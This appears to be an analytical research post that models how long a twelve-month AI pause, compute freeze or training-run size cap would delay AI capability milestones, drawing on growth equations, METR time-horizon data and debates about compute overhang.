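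AI agents seem to need more experiments than people do. When METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to work on the speedrun, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. The best two agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved genuine speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in a separate contest to improve only the optimizer and related settings, agents ran about 10,000 experiments to cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. METR thinks its set-up wasted compute, and both tests used now-outdated models, so newer agents may well use compute more efficiently.

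People who train large models tend to stress the need for large experiments. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The advice that led developers to build models too large for their data came partly from experiments that were too small. Reinforcement learning on reasoning would probably have achieved little with a model as weak as GPT-2.

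The Transformer is a less clear case. Its advantage grew enormously with scale, but in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments it was already more than sixfold at 10^15 operations, a tiny run even in 2017. A researcher with few chips would have noticed that it was better but would not have known how much its advantage would grow.

Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute one for the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could get better estimates by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff, or at least by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

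They also offer two simple models of what a cap might do. In the usual model, capability is effective compute, A × C, where A is the quality of methods and C is training compute, so better methods always help. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(A, C) × C, so better methods help only up to a level that the available compute can support. With C fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. Gundlach and colleagues' results rule out the usual model as a full description of the past, but they don't show that the extreme one is right. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for larger runs because they expected larger runs, and under a cap they would have good reason to look for methods that work at the capped size.

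A size cap would in one respect make those methods easier to find, because companies could still run experiments as large as the cap allows and would have more chips to run them on. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have occupied all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 for about eleven days. With four times as many chips, it would take less than three days. Researchers could therefore test far more ideas at full size, which they can rarely do when the frontier keeps moving. A freeze on R&D compute would remove this advantage, and a large cut would make experiments scarce. The dispute over substitution matters much more in those two cases than under a size cap.

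### How much growth a size cap would leave

With a cap on the size of training runs, effective compute would plausibly grow by a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year, most likely 2 to 6. Without the cap, run sizes would also grow fivefold a year, raising effective compute further.

The bottom of the range is the rate if pre-training improves as slowly as it did in Patel and Han's experiment and post-training adds nothing new. The more likely figures take the 1.6 to 2.2 times a year that Gundlach found for GPT-2-sized models and multiply it by a factor for post-training. Reasoning models came about seven years after the Transformer. If a tenfold gain like theirs comes once every seven years, that factor is about 1.4 a year, for a total of 2.2 to 3.1. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at 3 times a year, which would raise the total to between 4.8 and 6.6. The top of the range is Ho's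 best guess, on the assumption that none of the progress behind it depended on larger training runs.

Recent scores make the top of the range look rather high. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, a gain of 12 points in ten months means that effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better methods, grew about ninefold a year. If the compute used in training runs grew fivefold a year, better methods contributed less than a factor of two. The estimate of 6.5 points may be too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A lower figure would mean that effective compute grew faster.

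The small-scale results could understate or overstate how much AI improves with training compute held fixed. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 50 million times fewer than Grok 4, and Gundlach and colleagues' were smaller still. Experiments of that size miss most of what reinforcement learning can do, as well as methods that mainly keep very large runs from failing or let a model handle very long documents. But they probably exaggerate the value of carefully chosen data, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can learn from almost any useful text, and filtering too strictly would leave it with too little to train on.

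## A growth model fitted to past trends and what it implies for a twelve-month pause

Nobody has held compute fixed at the frontier for a year, as researchers can for a small model. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues instead took two trends that had held since 2019, steady growth in compute and in METR's time horizon, and worked out how the two would have to be related. They wanted to forecast what happens if compute growth slows in the late 2020s, but their equations can also be used to estimate the delay from a pause.

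### The two equations

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of a company's methods. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage Whitfill and colleagues assume only that F is smooth.

The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve:

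dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe research in whole economies.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If λ and β were both 1, a company whose methods had become twice as efficient would need twice the experimental compute to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

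The equation has no term for researchers because the model treats compute as the bottleneck. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems make AI research faster and faster without more chips.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation uses continuous growth rates, so fivefold growth a year is a rate of ln 5, or about 1.61. These rates are convenient because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Effective compute therefore grows at g(A) + g(C), where g means "growth rate of".

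Let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon that comes from a 1% rise in effective compute. Then

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

The next step replaces g(A) with something measurable. If experimental compute grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of ideas, E^λ / A^β goes up and methods improve faster. If it grows too slowly, they improve more slowly. The rate settles where the two forces balance, at λ × g(E) = β × g(A), which means that

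g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that a company divides its R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute, R, and the first formula becomes

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

The time horizon and R&D compute had both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. A constant γ means that F is a power law, Y = K × (AC)^γ, where K is a constant. If the power law continues to hold, the growth rate of the time horizon will stay proportional to that of compute. Halving compute's growth rate would halve the time horizon's, and if compute stopped growing, the time horizon would eventually stop growing too.

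Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. An earlier analysis of OpenAI by Ho and Whitfill put λ/β at about 0.95. With these values, if R&D compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, very close to the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025. The two estimates come from different data, so the match modestly supports the model.

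The claim that compute caused the growth in time horizons comes from the model's equations. The historical trends can't establish it, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio. OpenAI's staff, for example, also grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

### A test on open models

If the power law is right, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

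They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks. They fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation, over about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

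The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating the compute each model would have needed with an ideal balance of size and data, which raised the R² to 0.949. A slightly curved line fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972, which suggests that the diminishing returns to compute may be real.

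The test covers only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive. Both families also predate most of the reinforcement learning that companies now use, so a slope of 0.454 may not describe current models. The test also applies only to F, not to the second equation, which determines how much methods would improve during a pause.

### Forecasts under slower compute growth

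For the forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended the estimate to 2030 using the company's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an independent reason to expect a similar slowdown.

In this forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, against 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so more of its growth toward one month happens at the slower rate. On the long-run trend, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the milestone by only about a year, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a short forecast by a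 researcher who follows METR's measure.

Diminishing returns would make the delays much longer. With the curved line instead of the straight one, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

The projections came from a September 2025 article in The Information about a $350 billion computing bill for OpenAI. By February the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), and OODA Loop (2026) reports a later rise to about $750 billion. These totals may not cover the same costs. In the model, doubling a company's R&D compute eventually makes its horizon about 1.8 times as long, so extra spending on this scale would bring the 2033 date forward by an amount that depends on when the money is spent.

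These multi-year delays come from compute growth that slows and never speeds up again, so none of them applies to a twelve-month pause. They are closer to what would happen on the lowered path.

### What METR has measured since

AI has already progressed faster than both the 2029 and the 2033 forecasts predicted. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that when Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take about a working week. Under the long-run trend, that would have happened in late 2027 or 2028, and under the forecast with slower compute growth, around 2030.

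OpenAI's projected slowdown was not due until about 2028, so Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of how it would affect time horizons remains untested. But the trend they started from was wrong, because horizons have grown faster than their model allows for. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so the growth rate may already have stopped being constant when Whitfill and colleagues published. The latest figure is about 110 days (3.6 months).

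Under strict proportionality, halving the doubling time requires compute to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. No published measure of compute has grown nearly that fast.

The acceleration could partly reflect METR's choice of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, which had already reported a doubling time of about 3.5 months, notes that most of the tasks involve coding, an area companies have concentrated on. METR has also changed its tasks since then. But Epoch AI's capabilities index has also risen faster, gaining 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

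Something other than total compute must therefore have contributed. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much compute as pre-training. That would be a one-off gain, and the commenter thinks it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. AI systems may also be speeding up research. The model includes neither effect, and they have different implications for a pause, because the gain from scaling up reinforcement learning would run out while faster research might continue.

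### The model applied to a pause

Whitfill and colleagues did not model a pause, so the figures from here on are new calculations using their equations. The simplest case is a freeze on all R&D compute. In the final formula, the time horizon stops growing when R&D compute stops growing, so on the shifted path every later milestone arrives 12 months late.

That formula assumes that methods adjust at once to a change in compute, which is reasonable for a gradual slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that methods get halfway to their new growth rate within months. But that calculation assumes compute is growing rapidly, and in a freeze it doesn't grow at all, so the original equation for dA/dt gives a better answer.

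Suppose β is 1 and methods were improving 3.5-fold a year before the freeze. With experiments held constant, A then rises by the same absolute amount each month. It starts at 1, gains ln 3.5, or about 1.25, over the year, and ends at 2.25 instead of 3.5. If run size would otherwise have grown fivefold, the company is 8.6 months behind on the day the freeze ends. (The figure is 7.9 months if β is 0.5 and 9.4 months if β is 2.)

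The delay on the shifted path then grows. During the freeze, researchers used up more of the easy ideas than their compute would normally have allowed, so methods improve more slowly than before until experiments catch up. A year after the freeze ends, the delay is 10.7 months, and it continues to approach 12.

**A cap on run size** works differently, because experiments continue to grow and methods improve as fast as before. The final formula is misleading here. Total R&D compute doesn't slow down, since the company can give the spare chips to experiments, and so the formula predicts no delay at all. The earlier version, with separate terms for training and methods, gives

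delay on lifting = 12 × ln(growth in run size) / [ln(growth in run size) + ln(growth in A)]

With run size growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving 3.5-fold, the delay is 12 × 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.25), or 6.5 months. With Epoch AI's current figure of fivefold for run size, it is 6.7 months. If final runs use about a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the extra experiments run on the spare chips shorten the delay by less than a week.

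The table compares three pause designs, assuming fivefold growth in run size and experiments, 3.5-fold growth in A, and a β of 1. On the recovering path, training and experimental compute return to the old trend within a year after the pause ends.

| What stops for 12 months | Path afterwards | Delay on lifting | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training and experiments | Shifted | 12 | 12 | 12 |
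| All training and experiments | Recovering | 12 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Growth in R&D compute | Shifted | 8.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Growth in R&D compute | Recovering | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Growth in run size only | Shifted | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Growth in run size only | Recovering | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

*Delays in months, for the capability a company has reached by each date.*

For milestones more than a year or so after the pause, the path compute takes afterward matters much more than the pause's design. In the model, if compute returns to trend, even a full stop leaves progress less than three months behind by the end of the following year. Most of the experiments a company has ever run are recent, so those missed during the pause are soon far outnumbered by later ones.

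The recovering rows are probably too optimistic. In the model, capability rises as soon as compute does, but a company has to plan a run, complete it and do post-training, and may have to practise on intermediate runs first.

### Milestones that fall within the pause

A pause would delay near milestones less than distant ones. Under a cap on run size, AI would improve at about 44% of its normal speed, so a year under the cap would bring a little over five months of normal progress. A milestone otherwise three months away would arrive in almost seven months, while the cap was still in force.

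At the current doubling time, AI that can do one-month tasks is about seven months away. Under the cap, companies would still be a little under two months short of it when the year ended, and on the shifted path they would reach it in month 14, just under seven months late. If a company could return to the trend in run size as soon as the cap ended, it would reach the milestone about five months late, plus however long the new run took. Catching up can shorten the delay for this milestone only slightly, because most of it has already happened by the time the cap ends.

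### How sensitive the delay is to the growth rates

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for growth in run size. The rate at which methods improve is much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues derive their estimate of 3.5 by dividing horizon growth by γ to get the growth of effective compute, then subtracting the growth of training compute. The 95% interval for this estimate is about 2 to 37 a year.

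| Improvement in methods per year | Run size grows 4× | Run size grows 5× | Run size grows 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| 2× | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 3.5× | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 6× | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 10× | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 37× | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

*Delay in months at the end of a twelve-month cap on run size.*

The delay hardly changes across Epoch AI's interval for the growth of run size. Evidence from experiments and released models suggests that methods would most likely improve by a factor of 2 to 6 a year under a cap, which would make the delay about five to nine months. Even with the 60-fold catch-up rate at the top of MIRI's range, the delay would be more than three months.

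Time horizons have grown faster recently, which could mean that the lower rows apply. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If γ is still 0.454, effective compute must be growing about 160-fold a year. Run size accounts for fivefold growth, so methods must be improving about 32-fold a year. The delay would then be 3.8 months.

But γ may have changed instead. Suppose methods still improve 3.5-fold a year and reinforcement learning has made the time horizon more responsive to effective compute. A γ of about 0.81 would then explain the new trend, and the delay would remain 6.7 months. A γ estimated on 2024 models can't show which explanation is right. Repeating the test on a family of recent reasoning models of different sizes would narrow the range considerably.

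### Which assumptions matter for a pause

The power law matters less for estimating the effect of a pause than for the forecasts. Whatever the shape of F, a company reaches a given time horizon when its effective compute reaches a given level, with or without a pause. The delay is therefore the extra time its effective compute takes to reach that level. F affects the delay only indirectly, through the estimate of how fast methods improve.

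This also makes the delay less vulnerable to doubts about very long tasks. In a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main developers says that nobody has settled what a horizon of months or years would mean, partly because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that long involve working with other people. These doubts make it hard to say when AI will reach a three-year horizon, but a cap on run size delays the required effective compute by the same amount however one defines the milestone.

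Leaving researchers out of the model also matters little, at least if they are human. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which methods depend on both staff and experiments, with about two-thirds of the weight on staff. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By that estimate, about a tenth of normal progress would continue indefinitely under a freeze on R&D compute, as long as companies kept hiring at the old rate. The weights come from Ho and Whitfill's article listed on Epoch AI's page on software progress, which itself warns that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

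A more serious problem is that the cap calculation assumes better methods help equally at every scale, which wasn't true of the Transformer. If new methods helped only in larger runs, a cap would delay AI by nearly the full twelve months. But methods developed during the cap would start to work once runs grew again, so AI might then catch up quickly.

The model's stated scope ends when AI systems begin to drive research themselves, and there is now good evidence that this has started. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from internal evidence that AI was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz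 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Other researchers can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

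If the 1.7 figure is right, and AI systems could keep contributing at that rate under a cap on run size, the delay would fall from 6.7 months to about 4. A rule that also stopped companies from using AI in their own research would remove that contribution while it was in force. The model can't show how the speed-up would change during a pause, because its second equation has no term for AI systems' work.

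## Theory of catching up after a pause

Whitfill and colleagues use the path of compute after a pause as an input to their equations. People have argued about that path since at least 2023, mostly in essays with few numbers. The economist Gan has since built a model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that derives the amount of catching up from how fast a company's chips accumulate.

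### The overhang argument

Some opponents of a pause argue that the progress it delayed would arrive all at once afterwards. OpenAI made an early version of this argument in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which favoured short timelines partly because they would leave less of a compute overhang and so make a slower takeoff more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs would add directly to the overhang.

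*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 online debate about pausing, says that most pause proposals don't restrict research on better chips, because chips have so many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. If a government lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the whole improvement immediately. According to the essay, lifting it gradually would only partly help, because the hardware companies could legally use for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

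Those figures are for very long pauses. Over twelve months, a 2.5-year doubling time gives an improvement by a factor of only about 1.3. Nearly all of the overhang from a one-year pause would come from companies owning or renting more chips, which depends on how much they spend.

A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* predicts a much bigger jump. The commenter estimates that after a three-year pause, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, better algorithms would add another factor of 64, and companies would be willing to spend eight times as much, making the next training run about 32,000 times as large. But the hardware figure assumes that a fourfold gain between two generations of gaming card, measured when running models, would happen three more times in three years. Epoch AI's figure for growth in computing power per dollar, 1.49 times a year, gives a factor of only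 3.3 over the same period. The 32,000 also measures growth from the day the pause began. Companies would have made much of that progress anyway, and nothing in the overhang argument implies that they would end up further ahead than they would have without a pause.

Some still worry about a compute overhang. Gan notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed it in 2026 among the ways a pause can backfire, and that the AI Futures Project warns of a very fast takeoff if companies left compute unused under an international agreement and the agreement then ended.

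### Replies to the argument

AI Impacts points out that a pause leads to faster progress later only if companies can get back to roughly where they would have been, and either the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it. If the restriction stays in force, nobody can use the overhang. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of this outcome, which would make the delay much longer than planned.

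A restriction could end suddenly because a court struck it down, a rival's breakthrough alarmed the government, or it expired. A twelve-month pause with a fixed end date would end suddenly by design. AI Impacts therefore suggests deciding in advance what comes next, such as safety tests for large runs or a ceiling on run size that rises gradually. Such a ceiling could slow catching up considerably. Suppose run size had been growing fivefold a year before the pause and the ceiling rose tenfold a year after it. Companies would gain on the old trend by only a factor of two a year, so they would need about 2.3 years to make up the factor of five lost during the pause.

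**Limits on spending** would also reduce the overhang. Training runs grow fivefold each year, but cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. The rest comes mostly from bigger budgets. If budgets did not grow during the pause, the first run afterwards could be about 1.5 times as large as the last one before it, which would recover only three of the twelve months of lost growth in run size.

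*Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress, including chip research, chip factories, supporting infrastructure and new researchers. Several commenters disagree, because training the largest models accounts for only part of the demand for chips and customers would keep using existing models. One thinks a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. For a one-year pause, the commenters are probably closer to the truth about chips, because companies have already contracted for most of that year's deliveries. The essay's argument applies better to the years after the pause.

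**The need to scale in steps** is harder to quantify. The essay argues that many inputs to progress depend on one another in sequence, so working through an overhang might take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. AI Impacts adds that each generation of models helps to produce the next by bringing in revenue, investors, staff and data, and by speeding up research. A paused company would miss a round of these, so enough chips alone wouldn't restore it to its old trend. It is hard to judge from history how much this matters, because *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no examples.

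### Which kind of progress the pause holds back

An overhang can consist of things other than chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, computing power per dollar, and capability per unit of compute. Each input can improve by only a limited amount. In this model, an explosive takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level, so a company that reaches it with less progress in one input must have made more in another.

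In this model, the speed of the takeoff depends mostly on how much software improvement remains when it starts. The computers that trained an AI can then run many copies of it as researchers, and these copies improve software much faster than anyone can build supercomputers. A pause that held back software research would therefore make the takeoff faster once it came.

A cap on run size might do the opposite. Companies would keep improving their methods, so they would have less software progress left to make during the takeoff. But they would also have a stock of chips ready to use, and the model's assumption that larger investments take many months to have an effect would no longer hold. The model's author chose several parameters arbitrarily and warns that the model may be wrong in important ways. The model is better evidence that the type of pause matters than for any particular speed.

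### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Gan models a single company between two milestones. Capability, F, is 0 at Automated Coder and 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and it grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses for capability research. Without regulation, x is one half, with 5% of compute going to safety research and 45% to customers. The exponent ε is also one half, so four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. φ(F) represents the help that researchers get from the company's own models, and is ten times as high at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

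Gan scales φ so that the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example. Capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates. By the end, research is 28 times as fast as at the start, and the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, which is close to the recent growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. The scenario's other numbers are much less certain. Gan describes its magnitudes as judgments rather than estimates.

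### The replay identity

Suppose the company begins the takeoff τ months late. Its compute has grown in the meantime, so it can reproduce its original research effort with a smaller share of its chips. If G is the growth rate of compute and u is the number of months since the late start, then

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

The left side is the research compute the company uses u months into a takeoff that started late. The right side is what it would have used at the same point in a takeoff that started on time, with x₀ as the normal share of its compute that goes to research. Gan calls this the replay identity. Compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs only a quarter of its normal share. If that share is one half, it needs one eighth of its compute to reach every milestone exactly twelve months late, and can use the other three eighths for something else.

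Gan uses this result to design a policy in which the spare compute goes to safety research. The result also shows that for a twelve-month pause to cause a full twelve months of delay while chips kept accumulating, a government would have to hold capability research to about an eighth of the company's compute for another 18 months after the pause.

### The catch-up formula

If the company returns to using half of its compute for capability research, it moves faster than it would have at the same stage of the original path. To find out how much faster, rearrange the growth equation so that everything about capability is on one side and everything about time is on the other:

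dF / φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε × e^(γt) dt

K₀ is compute at the start of the takeoff, and γ = ε × G is the growth rate of research capacity. The left side is the research needed for the next small gain in capability, and the right side is the research the company does in the next moment. Adding up the right side between two dates gives a total proportional to the difference in e^(γt) between them.

Now let the company stop all capability research at month z for δ months. Consider a milestone that it would have reached at month t₀ and now reaches at month t_p. Without the stop, the research for that milestone happens between z and t₀. With the stop, it happens between z + δ and t_p. The amount needed is the same in both cases, so

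e^(γt_p) − e^(γ(z+δ)) = e^(γt₀) − e^(γz)

which rearranges to

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt₀) + C, with C = e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

C is the research that the company missed during the stop. φ drops out because the paused company has the same AI help at each level of capability as it would have had without the stop. So for given original dates, the result doesn't depend on how much AI speeds up research.

With Gan's numbers, research capacity doubles every year, so γ is ln 2 / 12 per month and e^(γt) is 2^(t/12). For a twelve-month pause starting at month 0, C is 2 − 1 = 1. The last milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, was originally due at month 18, where e^(γt₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, which corresponds to month 23.2. The milestone therefore arrives 5.2 months late, which matches the figure in Gan's appendix. The first milestone after the pause starts is delayed by the full twelve months.

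The other delays here are new calculations from the formula or the growth equation. If the stop begins at month 12, C is 2 and the last milestone arrives at month 27.3, which is 9.3 months late. The company has missed a more productive year of research and has less time left to make it up.

Dividing the formula through by e^(γt₀) gives the delay directly:

delay = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γδ) − 1) × e^(−γ(t₀ − z))]

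The start of the pause and the date of the milestone now appear only as the gap between them, t₀ − z. The length of the takeoff matters only because it determines how far away the last milestone is.

| Months from the start of the stop to the milestone's original date | Compute doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
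| 12 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

*Delay in months from a twelve-month stop in capability research, after which the company returns at once to its normal research share.*

For an 18-month takeoff, the 18-month row gives the delay of the last milestone if the pause begins at month 0, and the 6-month row gives the delay if it begins at month 12. Both delays are longer when compute grows more slowly, because the missed year is then a larger share of all the research done by the time the milestone arrives. With no compute growth, every milestone would be twelve months late. Compute growth will probably slow in the next few years, so a pause later in the decade may delay milestones by more than the first column shows.

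The length of the takeoff is also uncertain. Gan cites forecasts whose medians range from 9 to 18 months. If the takeoff would otherwise have lasted 9 months, a pause at its start would delay the last milestone by 8.1 months instead of 5.2.

### A shorter takeoff

After a stop at month 0, the company does 18 months' worth of research in 11.2 months, so the overhang argument is right to that extent. The effect is smaller near the end, where the upper half of the capability range takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. A stop at month 12 has a stronger effect, shortening the remaining six months of the takeoff to 3.3. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a twelve-month stop at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points because the company spends less time with dangerous models, but a stop that begins after about month 13 raises it.

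### Milder pauses in the same model

The growth equation also covers rules that slow research without stopping it. In one of Gan's examples, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute for the whole takeoff would delay the last milestone by twelve months. Because ε is one half, this cut of about 85% in research compute slows research by only about 60%. In another variant, a fifth of the compute used for safety research also advances capabilities, so a company that moved all its capability researchers' chips to safety work would continue capability research at almost half its normal speed.

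| Rule during the first twelve months of the takeoff | Delay when the rule ends | Delay of the last milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research stops | 12 | 5.2 |
| Capability research limited to 7.7% of compute | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Its compute moves to safety research, a fifth of which advances capabilities | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Research compute frozen at its starting level | 2.9 | 1.8 |

*Delays in months, for an 18-month takeoff with compute doubling every six months.*

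For the freeze, Whitfill and colleagues' model gave a delay of 8.6 months when the rule ended, three times as long as Gan's. In their model, the size of the training run contributes directly to capability, so freezing it slows progress immediately. In Gan's model, compute affects capability only through the speed of research. This difference also affects recovery from a full stop. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a company that returns to the old compute trend is 2.6 months behind a year after the stop ends. In Gan's model, the company is still 5.2 months behind after about eleven months, because extra chips help only as fast as it can use them for new research.

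A larger run produces a better model even with the same methods, so Gan's model probably understates the effect of a freeze, and the recovery in Whitfill and colleagues' model is probably too quick. Gan's model also can't represent a cap on run size alone, because it has no separate terms for final runs and experiments.

### Assumptions that would change the delay

The value of ε is a guess. If ε were 1, meaning that research speed was proportional to compute, a stop at month 0 would delay the last milestone by only 2.8 months. If ε were 0.25, the delay would be 7.6 months, the same as if compute doubled half as often.

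Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule. If the stock of chips stayed constant during the pause and then resumed its old growth, every milestone would be twelve months late. If compute instead grew 2.6 times during the pause, roughly what Anthropic has contracted for, and fourfold a year afterwards, the last milestone would be 7.1 months late.

A gradual restart has a similar effect. If research compute began at its pre-pause level and took a year to return to the old trend, the delay would be 7.4 months. In the basic model, the company switches half of its enlarged chip stock to capability research on the first day after the pause and loses nothing. If it instead needed three months to prepare before resuming research, the pause would in effect last 15 months and the last milestone would be 6.9 months late.

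The need to scale in steps could matter more than any of these. In Gan's model, φ depends only on the company's current capability, so the company can move through the later stages as fast as its compute allows. But some stages may take a fixed amount of time, for instance because researchers can't learn from a long training run until it finishes. Extra chips couldn't shorten those stages, so the delay would be closer to twelve months. Progress during the pause would shorten the delay. The model assumes the company learns nothing about capabilities while it waits, but real researchers could still plan.

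## Simulations of compute cuts when AI does AI research

Gan's model uses a single function to represent all the help that researchers get from AI. The AI Futures Model, a simulation that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, instead calculates that help step by step from a company's compute and staff. It can therefore estimate the effect of a rule that takes away chips that AI systems would have used for research.

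### From compute to faster research

The model's inputs are forecasts of a leading company's compute and human workforce. It divides the compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders.

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model assigns human programmers and AI coders to the tasks where they help most, then uses a formula to combine their work so that the slowest tasks hold back the rest. It counts a hundred times as much coding labour as only ten times as much, because many coders working in parallel are less useful than one very fast coder.

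Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company gets done:

X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the output of experiments, C is experiment compute, L is coding labour adjusted for parallel work, and α sets the weight of compute. The exponent ρ is about −0.155. Because it is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so a company with a fixed number of chips eventually reaches a ceiling even with unlimited coders. Under one set of parameter values, that ceiling is 15 times the research effort, but the developers' 90% interval runs from 2 to 201.

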